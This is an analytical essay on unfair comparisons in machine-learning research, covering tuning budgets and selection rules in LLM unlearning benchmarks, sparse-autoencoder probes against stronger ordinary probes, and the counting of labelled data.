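Tuning only for forgetting would select broken models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) show this in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, using TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them, often 10%. After the simplest kind of unlearning, the model responded to a question about the jobs of one author's parents by repeating "always". It scored 0.00 on all three measures of remaining knowledge,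 a perfect result for forgetting.

### How four methods trade forgetting against utility

The method that broke the model was gradient ascent, which runs training backwards and makes the answers in the forget set less likely. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

A larger α protects more of the model's other knowledge. But the loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so the method can keep lowering the probability of answers that the model has already forgotten.

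Negative preference optimization (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. Let *r* be the probability the model now gives an answer in the forget set, divided by the probability it gave that answer before unlearning. NPO's loss for the answer is

(2/β) × log(1 + *r*^β)

NPO's gradient is that of plain gradient ascent multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). This factor starts at 1, when *r* = 1. Once the answer has become a hundred times less likely (*r* = 0.01), the factor is 0.77 with β = 0.1 and 0.18 with β = 0.5. A larger β therefore makes NPO stop earlier. NPO usually includes the retain term, so α also needs tuning.

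SimNPO, a variant of NPO, drops the comparison with the original model. It uses the answer's average log-probability per token and an offset, δ, which sets how unlikely the answer must become before training pushes less strongly to lower its probability. The hyperparameters to tune are β, δ and α.

RMU works on activations rather than the probabilities of answers. At a chosen layer, it trains the model to turn its activations for forget-set text into a fixed random vector scaled by *c*, and to keep its activations for retain-set text close to what they were. The layer and *c* largely determine how much damage RMU does. For all four methods, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data also control how far the model moves from where it started.

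### Two winners from the same six trials

In this invented example, a team runs three trials each of methods A and B, with settings from gentle to strong, and scores forgetting and remaining utility from 0 to 1.

| Trial | Forgetting | Utility | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, gentle | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| A, medium | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| A, strong | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| B, gentle | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
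| B, medium | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| B, strong | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

A wins by 0.82 to 0.80 if the team keeps each method's trial with the highest harmonic mean, but B wins by 0.70 to 0.60 if the team keeps the trial with the most forgetting among those with a utility of at least 0.90. Both methods got three trials, and the team measured every trial correctly.

A worse problem arises if the team selects by one rule and reports by the other. If it keeps the strong trial of A for its harmonic mean and a reader then requires a utility of at least 0.90, method A appears to fail completely, although its medium trial would have passed.

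### Selected without privacy, scored with it

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, using the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The paper states that each method got 27 tuning trials, because tuning can improve even simple baselines considerably. The grids it lists come to 20 trials for gradient difference, 24 for SimNPO and 27 for NPO and RMU, so the budgets were similar but not quite equal.

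The unlearning methods were scored on forgetting, utility and privacy. The privacy score is based on membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data. A model scores well if the attacks give the same results on it as on a reference model that was never trained on the forget set. It can therefore lose points for forgetting too much, because the results also differ if it gives an answer a far lower probability than the reference model does.

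A developer wouldn't have that reference model, since unlearning is meant to avoid the retraining that produces it. Dorna and colleagues therefore chose each method's trial using only the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. They then ranked the chosen models twice, with and without privacy in the final score. The table shows four of the eight methods and the reference model.

| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Final score with privacy | Final score without privacy |
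|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (5th) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.69 (4th) |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 (8th) | 0.87 (1st) |
| Never saw the forget set | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Gradient difference falls from first place to last, and SimNPO rises from sixth to first. The two rankings use the same models and differ only in the formula for the final score.

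Gradient difference ranked last, but this is weak evidence that the method is bad for privacy. The selection rule favored as much forgetting as utility would allow, and it selected a trial that forgot nearly everything. A trial with a lower learning rate or a larger α might have had a much better privacy score, but the rule did not take that score into account. The same applies to NPO. The ranking with privacy evaluates models on a goal they were not tuned for, which favors a method that happens to stop early, as SimNPO did here.

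The ranking without privacy has a different fault. It rewards methods for forgetting more than the reference model, which never learned the data and which unlearning is supposed to imitate. The reference model's harmonic mean of forgetting and utility is only about 0.47, and six of the eight methods score higher. (Both of the paper's tables list 0.58 for the reference model, but that score includes privacy.)

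Which ranking is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone who has to honour a request to delete personal data should care whether the deletion leaves traces, and would want the score to include privacy. Someone removing instructions for making a toxin can worry less about forgetting too much, as long as the model still works. Dorna and colleagues also found a weakness in the privacy measures. Most of them were good at distinguishing models trained on the forget set from models that weren't, but their results often changed when the researchers compressed an unlearned model to four bits per weight.

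Dorna and colleagues also defend tuning on the same examples used for the final forgetting score, which would be a mistake elsewhere. The developer knows exactly which material the model must forget, so checking a trial against that material is part of the job. This seems right for the forget set, but it doesn't extend to utility, where the claim is about all the questions users might ask and the winner's curse still applies.

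### The same settings for every method

Some papers use one set of training settings throughout and call that fair. *MMUNLEARNER* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that handle images as well as text. The method aims to make a model unable to recognise a person in a picture while keeping what it knows about that person from text. It estimates how much each weight matters for the pictures to be forgotten and for the knowledge to be kept. It then applies the forgetting update only to weights that matter at least as much for the pictures as for the knowledge.

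The paper uses the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data for every method, "for a fair comparison". These settings come from the benchmarks' published code, so there is no sign that they were chosen to favour the paper's own method. The results below are the percentages of picture questions answered correctly on MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented people with portraits. A good method lowers the scores in the forget columns and leaves those in the retain columns unchanged.

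| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, forget | LLaVA-1.5-7B, retain | Qwen2-VL-7B, forget | Qwen2-VL-7B, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45.8 | 45.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 43.2 | 45.0 | 50.4 | 51.5 |
| Gradient difference | 40.0 | 44.3 | 54.4 | 38.8 |
| NPO | 43.2 | 45.2 | 49.6 | 49.5 |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 56.0 |

On LLaVA, NPO lowered the score on the forget questions by 2.6 points and didn't lower the score on the retain questions, so there was room for a higher learning rate or more passes. MMUnlearner lowered the two scores by 14.6 and 1.0 points. The table therefore compares MMUnlearner with a version of NPO that had barely started to unlearn, though MMUnlearner may well be the better method.

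Gradient difference lowered Qwen's score by 17.2 points on the questions it was meant to retain and by 0.8 points on those it was meant to forget. A developer who saw that result would change the settings and try again.

Shared settings are especially hard to defend here because MMUnlearner applies its forgetting update to only some of the weights, so at the same learning rate it makes a different overall change to the model than a method that updates all of them. As with the LoRA variants, a shared learning rate may suit some methods and not others. On CLEAR, their other benchmark, Huo and colleagues found that minor hyperparameter changes made models collapse to 0% accuracy, and they advise against treating the CLEAR results as decisive.

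The methods also used different data. MMUnlearner uses text questions about the people to be forgotten as examples of knowledge to keep when it chooses weights. The baselines trained only on picture questions, so part of MMUnlearner's advantage in keeping text knowledge could come from those text questions.

### Twenty-five configurations for the new method

Li and colleagues tuned their baselines and published the grids they searched. Their paper starts from a fault in NPO. After unlearning that one author "typically writes her books in English", a model still answered that she mainly writes in English. NPO had made the exact sentence unlikely, but the model gave a paraphrase instead.

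Their remedy is to push down the model's own likely alternatives as well. One version, BS-T, does this for the most likely tokens at each position, and the other, BS-S, does it for whole answers sampled from the model. These are the numbers of configurations in the grids:

| Method | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 (no method-specific search) |
| Gradient difference | 7 |
| NPO | 12 |
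| WGA (gradient ascent with a weight for each token) | 18 |
| SimNPO | 20 |
| RMU | 21 |
| BS-T (proposed) | 25 |
| BS-S (proposed) | 25 |

Li and colleagues tried more configurations for each proposed version than for any baseline, and about twice as many as for NPO. They followed OpenUnlearning in selecting trials by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, and they also used this mean as their main score.

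BS-S had the highest score in all nine TOFU comparisons (three model sizes by three forget-set sizes), with a lead over NPO of 0.01 to 0.07. If the scores of trials were roughly normal, running 25 random trials instead of 12 would raise the expected best score by about a third of a standard deviation. That would account for a lead of 0.01 if the standard deviation between trials were only 0.03, which is quite possible for methods this sensitive to their settings. To account for a lead of 0.07, it would have to be about 0.2. So the extra configurations could plausibly explain the 0.01 leads, which occurred when the two larger models had to forget 10% of the authors, but probably not the larger leads.

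The comparison is also limited because Li and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.00001 for every method on TOFU, whereas Dorna and colleagues searched over it. Both groups tested gradient difference on the one-billion-weight Llama model with 10% of the authors to forget, and both selected by forgetting and utility. Gradient difference beat NPO, RMU and SimNPO in Dorna and colleagues' OpenUnlearning results, but in Li and colleagues' results it scored 0.52, behind NPO and RMU at 0.58 each. The learning rate is a likely reason the rankings differ, because a higher rate lets gradient difference forget much more, but the two groups also scale their scores differently.

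SimNPO's position relative to NPO also depends on the target. SimNPO scored 0.53 to NPO's 0.15 in the OpenUnlearning ranking that includes privacy, and 0.49 to NPO's 0.69 in the one that excludes it. Li and colleagues left privacy out of their score, and NPO beat SimNPO in all nine of their TOFU comparisons. SimNPO's gain over NPO thus disappears when the scoring rule changes, but this doesn't show that it would disappear if NPO got more tuning. For BS-S, a direct test of the effect of tuning would be to give NPO 25 configurations, including several learning rates, and select by the same rule.

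### One hundred configurations each

Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, gave every method a much larger budget. On TOFU, they ran 100 configurations per method with five random seeds each, for a total of 500 runs per method on every model except the largest, Gemma-3-12b. On that model, they ran each configuration once and left out NPO because of the compute required.

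The paper's own method, partial model collapse (PMC), samples several answers to a forget question from the current model, picks the one least like the original model's answer, and trains on that. Repeating this moves the model away from its original answers without ever training on the answers to be forgotten.

Scholten and colleagues plotted every trial instead of choosing one per method, with forgetting on one axis and utility on the other, and looked at the Pareto frontier. A trial is on the frontier if no other trial is at least as good on both aims and better on one. In the invented example, the medium trial of A is off the frontier because the medium trial of B forgets more and keeps more utility. The other five trials are on it. Readers could see from the plot that A is better if they need very strong forgetting and B is better if they need a utility above 0.90, so the team wouldn't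 have to pick a selection rule for them.

PMC extended the frontier on all three models, so its advantage doesn't depend on how a reader weighs forgetting against utility. That is stronger evidence than a lead in one combined score. The use of five seeds also strengthens the evidence, because unlearning runs can be very unstable. Scholten and colleagues found that gradient checkpointing, a memory-saving technique that shouldn't affect the result, led to entirely different runs even with the same settings and seed.

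Equal numbers of configurations didn't mean equal coverage, though. For NPO, the 100 configurations combined ten values of the retain weight, from 0.5 to 1.5, with ten values of β, from 0.05 to 0.2, while the learning rate and the number of passes stayed fixed. Dorna and colleagues ran only 27 trials of NPO but searched more widely, with three learning rates, retain weights from 1 to 5 and values of β from 0.05 to 0.5. Trying a second learning rate might have added a lot more than trying a tenth value of β in such a narrow range, which probably added very little.

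PMC had the same fixed learning rate as NPO and SimNPO, but it trained for up to 20 passes over the data instead of ten. This probably put the baselines at little disadvantage, because in a separate experiment on the smallest model they stopped improving after about ten passes, while PMC kept improving.

The choice of measure may have helped PMC more. Scholten and colleagues measured forgetting with ROUGE-L, which counts how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer. PMC picks its training answers by their ROUGE-L distance from the original model's answers, which scored 0.92 to 0.99 against the correct ones. PMC was therefore training almost directly on the measure that decided the comparison. Empty answers also do well on this measure, and the Llama models typically ended up giving them to forget questions.

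Scholten and colleagues state openly that their goal is to remove information from a model's outputs, not to imitate a model that never saw the data. An empty answer is a success by that standard. They also attacked the unlearned models by sampling 100 answers per question and by forcing answers to begin with "The answer is:", and PMC leaked less than the baselines. But a privacy score like OpenUnlearning's could well rank PMC differently, because a model that gives empty answers about certain authors is easy to distinguish from one that was never trained on data about them.

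### Reading a frontier from published scores

A reader can sometimes check for a frontier without any new runs. Li and colleagues also tested their methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. On a model with seven billion weights, they report these accuracies, where 0.25 is random guessing and MMLU is a test of general knowledge:

| Method | Biology (lower is better) | Cybersecurity (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
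|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| RMU | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| BS-T | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| BS-S | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

BS-S beats NPO on all three measures, so NPO ranks lower however the aims are weighted. BS-S removes slightly more biology knowledge than RMU but also preserves slightly less general knowledge. A reader who cares most about general knowledge could reasonably choose RMU, although the paper says BS-S has the best trade-off. With one chosen trial per method, it's also unclear whether a slightly stronger RMU setting would have matched BS-S on biology at the same MMLU score. A plot of all 21 RMU configurations beside the 25 for BS-S would show this.

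Methods need equal tuning even when they are compared by their frontiers. Each extra run can only extend a method's frontier or leave it unchanged, so a method with more runs tends to look better, just as it does with a single score.

### Blending weights instead of training again

Hundreds of runs per method are affordable with small models but not with large ones. A cheaper way to put methods on equal terms is to blend the weights of the original model with those of the unlearned one:

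blended weights = (1 − *a*) × original weights + *a* × unlearned weights

Setting *a* = 0 gives the original model, and *a* = 1 gives the unlearned one. Values in between usually give milder unlearning, and trying them requires evaluation but no further training. A researcher can adjust *a* for each method until all the models have, say, 95% of the original utility, and then compare how much they have forgotten. In the invented example, the researcher would adjust this one number instead of choosing among the gentle, medium and strong trials.

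Dorna and colleagues discuss an earlier benchmark that calibrated methods by merging models in this way. Their main objection is that it measured both forgetting and utility by extraction strength, which is based on how much of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest. Extraction strength did best overall in their own tests of forgetting measures, but it doesn't measure privacy or whether answers about the forgotten material are still fluent. The fairness of matching methods by utility depends on how well utility is measured.

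Blending also can't make up for bad tuning. It only produces models on the straight line between two sets of weights, and a different learning rate or β could lead to a better model off that line. Blending may also put some methods at a disadvantage. Scholten and colleagues saw PMC's utility drop sharply when its answers collapsed and then recover quickly. They suspect that no straight path of good models connects the final model to the original. If they're right, a half-and-half blend could be worse than either model, and a comparison at matched utility would make PMC look worse than it is.

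## Sparse autoencoder probes against stronger ordinary probes

Probes are easier to score than unlearning methods because every test example has a label and there are no competing aims to balance, but the baselines can still be too weak. Early studies reported that probes trained on SAE features beat ordinary probes, which use a model's activations directly. Part of that advantage disappeared when researchers put more work into the ordinary probes.

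An SAE loses some of the information in the activations, so with plenty of labelled examples an SAE probe should do slightly worse than an ordinary probe. Researchers hoped it would do better when learning is hard. If the SAE has already separated the activations into recognisable concepts, a probe needs only a few of them and should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

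### Five ordinary probes and six SAE probes

Each dataset is built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. Kantamneni and colleagues ran Gemma-2-9B on every text and recorded the layer 20 activation at the last token, which can carry information about all the text before it. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and got the same overall result.

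They trained five kinds of ordinary probe: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each kind got ten trials per dataset.

To build an SAE probe, the researchers used an SAE to convert each activation into a long list of feature values. They kept the *k* features whose averages differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained logistic regression on those. They used three SAEs, with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features, and set *k* to 16 or 128, which makes six SAE probes.

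The score is the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues asked how much adding SAE probes would help someone who already has ordinary probes. They call their test the "quiver of arrows", where each method is an arrow.

For each dataset, they first pick the ordinary probe with the highest AUC on the selection data and record its AUC on the test data. Then they add the SAE probes and pick again by the selection data, from the whole set this time. The winner may be an SAE probe or the same ordinary probe as before. They record its test AUC too, and the difference is the value that SAE probes add:

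added value = test AUC of the pick from all probes − test AUC of the pick from ordinary probes

Here is an invented example with one SAE probe and the best ordinary probe for each of four tasks.

| Task | Ordinary probe, selection / test | SAE probe, selection / test | Test AUC of the pick from ordinary probes | Test AUC of the pick from all probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
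| B | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Compared head-to-head, the SAE probe has a lower average test AUC than the baseline (0.805 against 0.8125). Yet adding it to the probes available for selection raises the average to 0.8225, mostly because of task B, where it does better on both the selection data and the test data. The head-to-head average doesn't show this gain because it also counts the SAE probe's results on tasks such as A, where nobody would use it.

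On task D the SAE probe is better on the test data, but the user can't tell this from the selection data and so gains nothing. A researcher who took the higher test score on every task would report an average of 0.8375 and a gain of 0.025, two and a half times the real gain. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, the study's first authors, write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they made this mistake early on. They took the best test score, and SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but after switching to selection data they couldn't reliably tell which method was better.

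The test also guards against comparing an SAE probe only with a weak baseline. An SAE probe that beats logistic regression but loses to nearest neighbours adds nothing, provided nearest neighbours also does better than the SAE probe on the selection data.

### Ample data and four harder conditions

With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, an SAE probe scored best on the selection data for 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

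To test scarce data, Kantamneni and colleagues tried 20 training-set sizes, starting at two examples. To test class imbalance, they varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any of these settings, although they did better on the selection data for up to 40 datasets.

The quiver test doesn't work for label noise or distribution shift, because the selection data no longer resemble the test data. In these conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression on the activations with a single SAE probe. When they flipped up to half of the training labels, the SAE probe did worse on average than logistic regression.

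To test the probes under distribution shift, they trained them on eight datasets and tested them on altered versions, for example with the texts translated or historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. The SAE probe often did worse here too. In one task, which was to detect the phrase "living room", a feature for living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all.

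Kantamneni and colleagues also asked a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, in case irrelevant features were causing the losses under shift. Keeping only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised the AUC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two of three shifted datasets and didn't help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses. Ordinary probes have trouble with shifts too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both linear probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts.

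### Pooling over tokens

These probes use only the last token, which is a disadvantage when the evidence is spread through a text. One remedy is max pooling, which takes each feature's highest value across all tokens. With max pooling, SAE probes looked much more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues then improved the ordinary probes in a similar way and reran the comparison.

| Comparison | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
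|---|---|
| Both read the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probe has max pooling, ordinary probe reads the last token | 19.6% |
| Each can use pooling or the last token | 8.7% |

The paper reports 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the percentages correspond to one, nine and four datasets out of 46. The SAE advantage therefore shrank by five datasets. That is a small number for estimating how often SAE probes win in general, but it is enough to show that the second comparison was misleading.

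The improved ordinary probe uses attention pooling. It learns two vectors, *q* and *v*. For a text with activations *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, its score is

score = Σ *w*ₜ (*x*ₜ·*v*), where *w*ₜ = exp(*x*ₜ·*q*) / Σₛ exp(*x*ₛ·*q*)

The attention-pooled ordinary probe uses a vector *v* to score how strongly each token suggests "yes" and a vector *q* to determine how much weight the token gets. On the Manhattan dataset, the better of two max-pooled SAE probes had an AUC of 0.805, ahead of the ordinary last-token probe at 0.780 but well behind the attention-pooled probe at 0.872.

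Using max pooling for both methods would have been unfair because it suits SAE features much better than raw activations, just as a shared learning rate can favour one method. If an SAE feature represents one concept, its highest value indicates whether that concept appears anywhere in the text. A single coordinate of a raw activation usually mixes many concepts, so its highest value is hard to interpret. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used max pooling for both methods on a single dataset about biological weapons and found a small advantage for SAE probes.

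The last comparison still isn't fully equal, because the ordinary probe learned how to weight the tokens while the SAE probe used a fixed rule. An SAE probe with attention pooling might recover some of the lost wins. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a more even set-up, in which the linear and SAE probes both combine the tokens with an aggregation function before classification.

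### Choices that helped one side or the other

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the ordinary probes did best there. A commenter on "Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing" objected to using one layer for every task, arguing that some concepts may have a few clean features at other layers but not at layer 20. In that case, an ordinary probe can still combine many weakly related directions, while an SAE probe is restricted to *k* features. The commenter suggested including each method at several layers in the set of candidate methods. A respondent conceded that the fixed layer favoured ordinary probes somewhat but doubted that it made a big difference.

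The limit on *k* may matter more. Performance rose with *k* on almost all the datasets, and the researchers tried values up to 512 in one experiment, but their main SAE probes stopped at 128. When the best value lies at or beyond the edge of the search space, the method is probably not fully tuned. The researchers limited *k* because a probe with few features is easier to interpret and may overfit less. But the results apply to SAE probes with at most 128 features, and a probe that used all the SAE's features might do better.

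The choice of SAE also handicapped the probe for distribution shift. Kantamneni and colleagues used one with an average of 114 active features per token because descriptions of its features were available online. SAEs with more active features had made better probes in their own tests, and elsewhere in the paper they used one of the same width that averaged 193.

Other choices favoured the SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues picked the sparsity of the SAEs and the values of *k* partly by average test AUC, which they acknowledge slightly leaks test data. The SAE probes also had at least as many trials. The five kinds of ordinary probe had ten trials each, or 50 in total, and the six SAE probes would have had 60 if each also got ten. These advantages would have been a serious problem if the SAE probes had won narrowly, but they can't explain why the SAE probes failed to win.

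The treatment of ties is harder to classify. With very few training examples, most probes had a perfect AUC on the selection data, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. This makes the quiver test close to a head-to-head comparison at these training set sizes. It still shows that the SAE probes had no large advantage there, but someone who kept the ordinary probe in a tie might have gained a little from having both types.

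### Classifiers that use every SAE feature

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different kind of SAE probe. They summed each feature's values over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained logistic regression on every feature. They tested this on three Gemma-2 models with datasets about jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language.

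The measure, macro F1, accounts for both missed and wrong predictions of each class and runs from 0 to 1. Across different amounts of training data for detecting toxic language in several languages, the SAE classifiers scored between 0.85 and 0.90 and ordinary probes between 0.80 and 0.85. But the ordinary probe used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used the whole text. The other baseline, based on word counts, used the whole text but not the model's activations. The results therefore don't show whether the advantage comes from the SAE or from pooling across tokens.

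The SAE probes probably also had a larger search. For each model, Gallifant and colleagues considered three layers, two SAE widths, three pooling rules, and features with or without conversion to 0 and 1. That makes 36 combinations if they ran them all, compared with three layers for the ordinary probe. In tests of transfer between languages, they recommend the full set of SAE features for its peak performance, although a small selection of features did better on average. A method with more variable results will tend to have a higher peak even if it isn't better on average.

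Kantamneni and colleagues tested the conversion to 0 and 1 and found that it made SAE probes worse. Their test is inconclusive because they took each feature's maximum across tokens instead of its sum, and used 128 features instead of all of them. A feature that is weakly active on many tokens can have a sum above 1 even though its maximum is below 1.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that, for image models, classifiers using SAE features generalised better to shifted images than classifiers using the original features, except with the ResNet model. The SAEs had extra training on the ImageNet collection of photographs, but sparsity itself probably helped, because SAEs with the same training and no sparsity penalty did about as well as the original features.

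### Why the two studies can't settle the question

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) discuss this disagreement in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies. Kantamneni and colleagues and Gallifant and colleagues both examined pooling, so its presence alone can't explain why they disagree. Their studies also differ in data, feature selection and classifier training. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude from Kantamneni and colleagues' own before-and-after comparison that the baseline matters. They leave open whether the baseline explains the whole difference between the papers, because finding out would require matching the model, data, feature selection and classifier.

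This does limit what the two papers show, but the evidence still isn't evenly balanced. Most of the apparent SAE wins disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues gave ordinary probes access to the whole text, a baseline that Gallifant and colleagues didn't run. It would be fairly easy to run the missing experiments, which are to test an attention-pooled ordinary probe on Gallifant and colleagues' tasks and to test Gallifant and colleagues' full-feature classifier on the 113 datasets. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a broader comparison that would combine different SAEs with the same feature-selection rules and include ordinary probes with matched labels and tuning budgets. They recommend starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe if you already know what to detect.

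### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also published negative results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, then tested the probes on different datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests).

A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.999 on the shifted data. SAE probes with about 20 features fitted the training data well but did noticeably worse after the shift. The researchers suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat data, so they retrained or fine-tuned them on conversations. This closed only about half of the gap. The result is more convincing because the extra work went into the method that did worse.

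They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. After the shift, these scored 0.048 lower than probes on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with fine-tuned SAEs. Since these probes weren't restricted to a few features, the SAEs must have lost or distorted some useful information. Pooling helped only a little on this task, perhaps because Gemma already gathers the relevant information on the token that ends the user's message.

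The ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.999, which is good evidence that SAE probes aren't needed for this task. It also means that the experiment couldn't have shown a useful advantage for them. When Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, they cited this experiment along with the results of Kantamneni and colleagues and negative findings on unlearning and steering.

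Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that probing with a few features doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. He expects that even with a perfect SAE, such probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thinks the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that an SAE should be useful for tasks people care about, and that doing much worse than a linear probe suggests it hasn't found the right concepts.

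Smith and colleagues say their result may have occurred because harmful intent doesn't reduce to a few concepts or because their SAEs didn't learn the right ones. A probe's failure doesn't show which explanation is right, which supports Marks's objection. Other experiments suggest that current SAEs are far from perfect. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Someone choosing a classifier will still care more about the score than about the cause of the failure.

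Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of them. The pruning experiment on three datasets was a small version of this test, but a language model chose the features.

SAEs did help the DeepMind project find flaws in its dataset. Smith and colleagues inspected the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts and found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training any of the final probes, so the linear probe that scored 0.999 also benefited from work done with an SAE.

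An ordinary probe can help find such problems too. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through an SAE feature that the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. They later found the same pattern by running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly. But they already knew what they were looking for, and Kantamneni and Engels write that the work was considerably easier with the existing SAE tools. They suggest a benchmark in which researchers investigate many such problems in a short time. A fair version would give users of both methods the same number of hours and equally good tools for inspecting their probes.

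## Counting labels when probes are compared with fine-tuned models

Kantamneni and colleagues gave their SAE probes and ordinary probes the same labelled examples, even when there were only a few. This is harder to do when a probe is compared with a prompted or fine-tuned language model, because each method uses labels at a different stage. In AxBench, for example, LoReFT learned from 144 examples per concept and the prompt used none. Many papers report only the number of training labels, which can leave out most of the labels a method needed.

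### What belongs in the budget

A labelled-data budget is the number of labelled examples someone needs to produce a finished classifier. It includes training examples and any examples used to choose settings, such as a probe's layer, a prompt's wording, when to stop fine-tuning, or the threshold above which a monitor raises an alarm. Test examples used only for the final score don't count, because a user could build the same classifier without them.

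Labels from a stronger model belong in the budget too, but they are best listed separately from human labels because they are cheap and repeat the stronger model's mistakes. If that model also labelled the test data, a classifier trained on its labels gets credit for copying those mistakes, which gives it an advantage over a classifier that never saw them.

Suppose the team with the support emails trains its new method on 1,000 labelled emails and uses 500 more to choose its settings. The baseline gets only the 1,000, so it is trained on 700 and the other 300 are used to choose its settings. The team could describe both as trained with "a set of 1,000 labelled emails". Suppose also that the two methods are identical, and that their error rate with *n* training labels is 16% × (1,000/*n*)^0.3.

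| | Training labels | Selection labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 1,000 | 500 | 16.0% |
| Baseline | 700 | 300 | 17.8% |
| Baseline, retrained on everything after selection | 1,000 | the same 300 | 16.0% |
| Either method with 1,500 labels, retrained on everything | 1,500 | 500 of the same | 14.2% |

The new method's apparent 1.8-point advantage comes from the extra labels. The baseline's selection scores are also noisier, with a standard error of about 2.2 points compared with 1.6. Retraining the baseline on all 1,000 emails once the settings are fixed would close the gap in this example. In practice it might not close it completely, because the best settings for 700 emails may not be the best for 1,000, and no emails would be left for deciding when to stop training. The simplest remedy is to give both methods all 1,500 labels and allow any split for each.

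### Uncounted labels in earlier work

Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Researchers usually test it by hiding most of the labels in a fully labelled dataset. Oliver, Odena and colleagues pointed out in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) that in many papers, researchers hid only training labels. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they trained on 1,000 labels and chose their settings with about 7,000 others, although anyone who really had 8,000 labels would train on most of them.

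Without the extra labels, the methods would be hard to tell apart. In Oliver and colleagues' SVHN results, the three best methods had error rates of 5.35%, 5.63% and 5.65%. An error rate this size has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points when measured on 7,000 images and 2.3 points on 100. Even allowing for the errors that the methods share, 100 images would be far too few to distinguish them.

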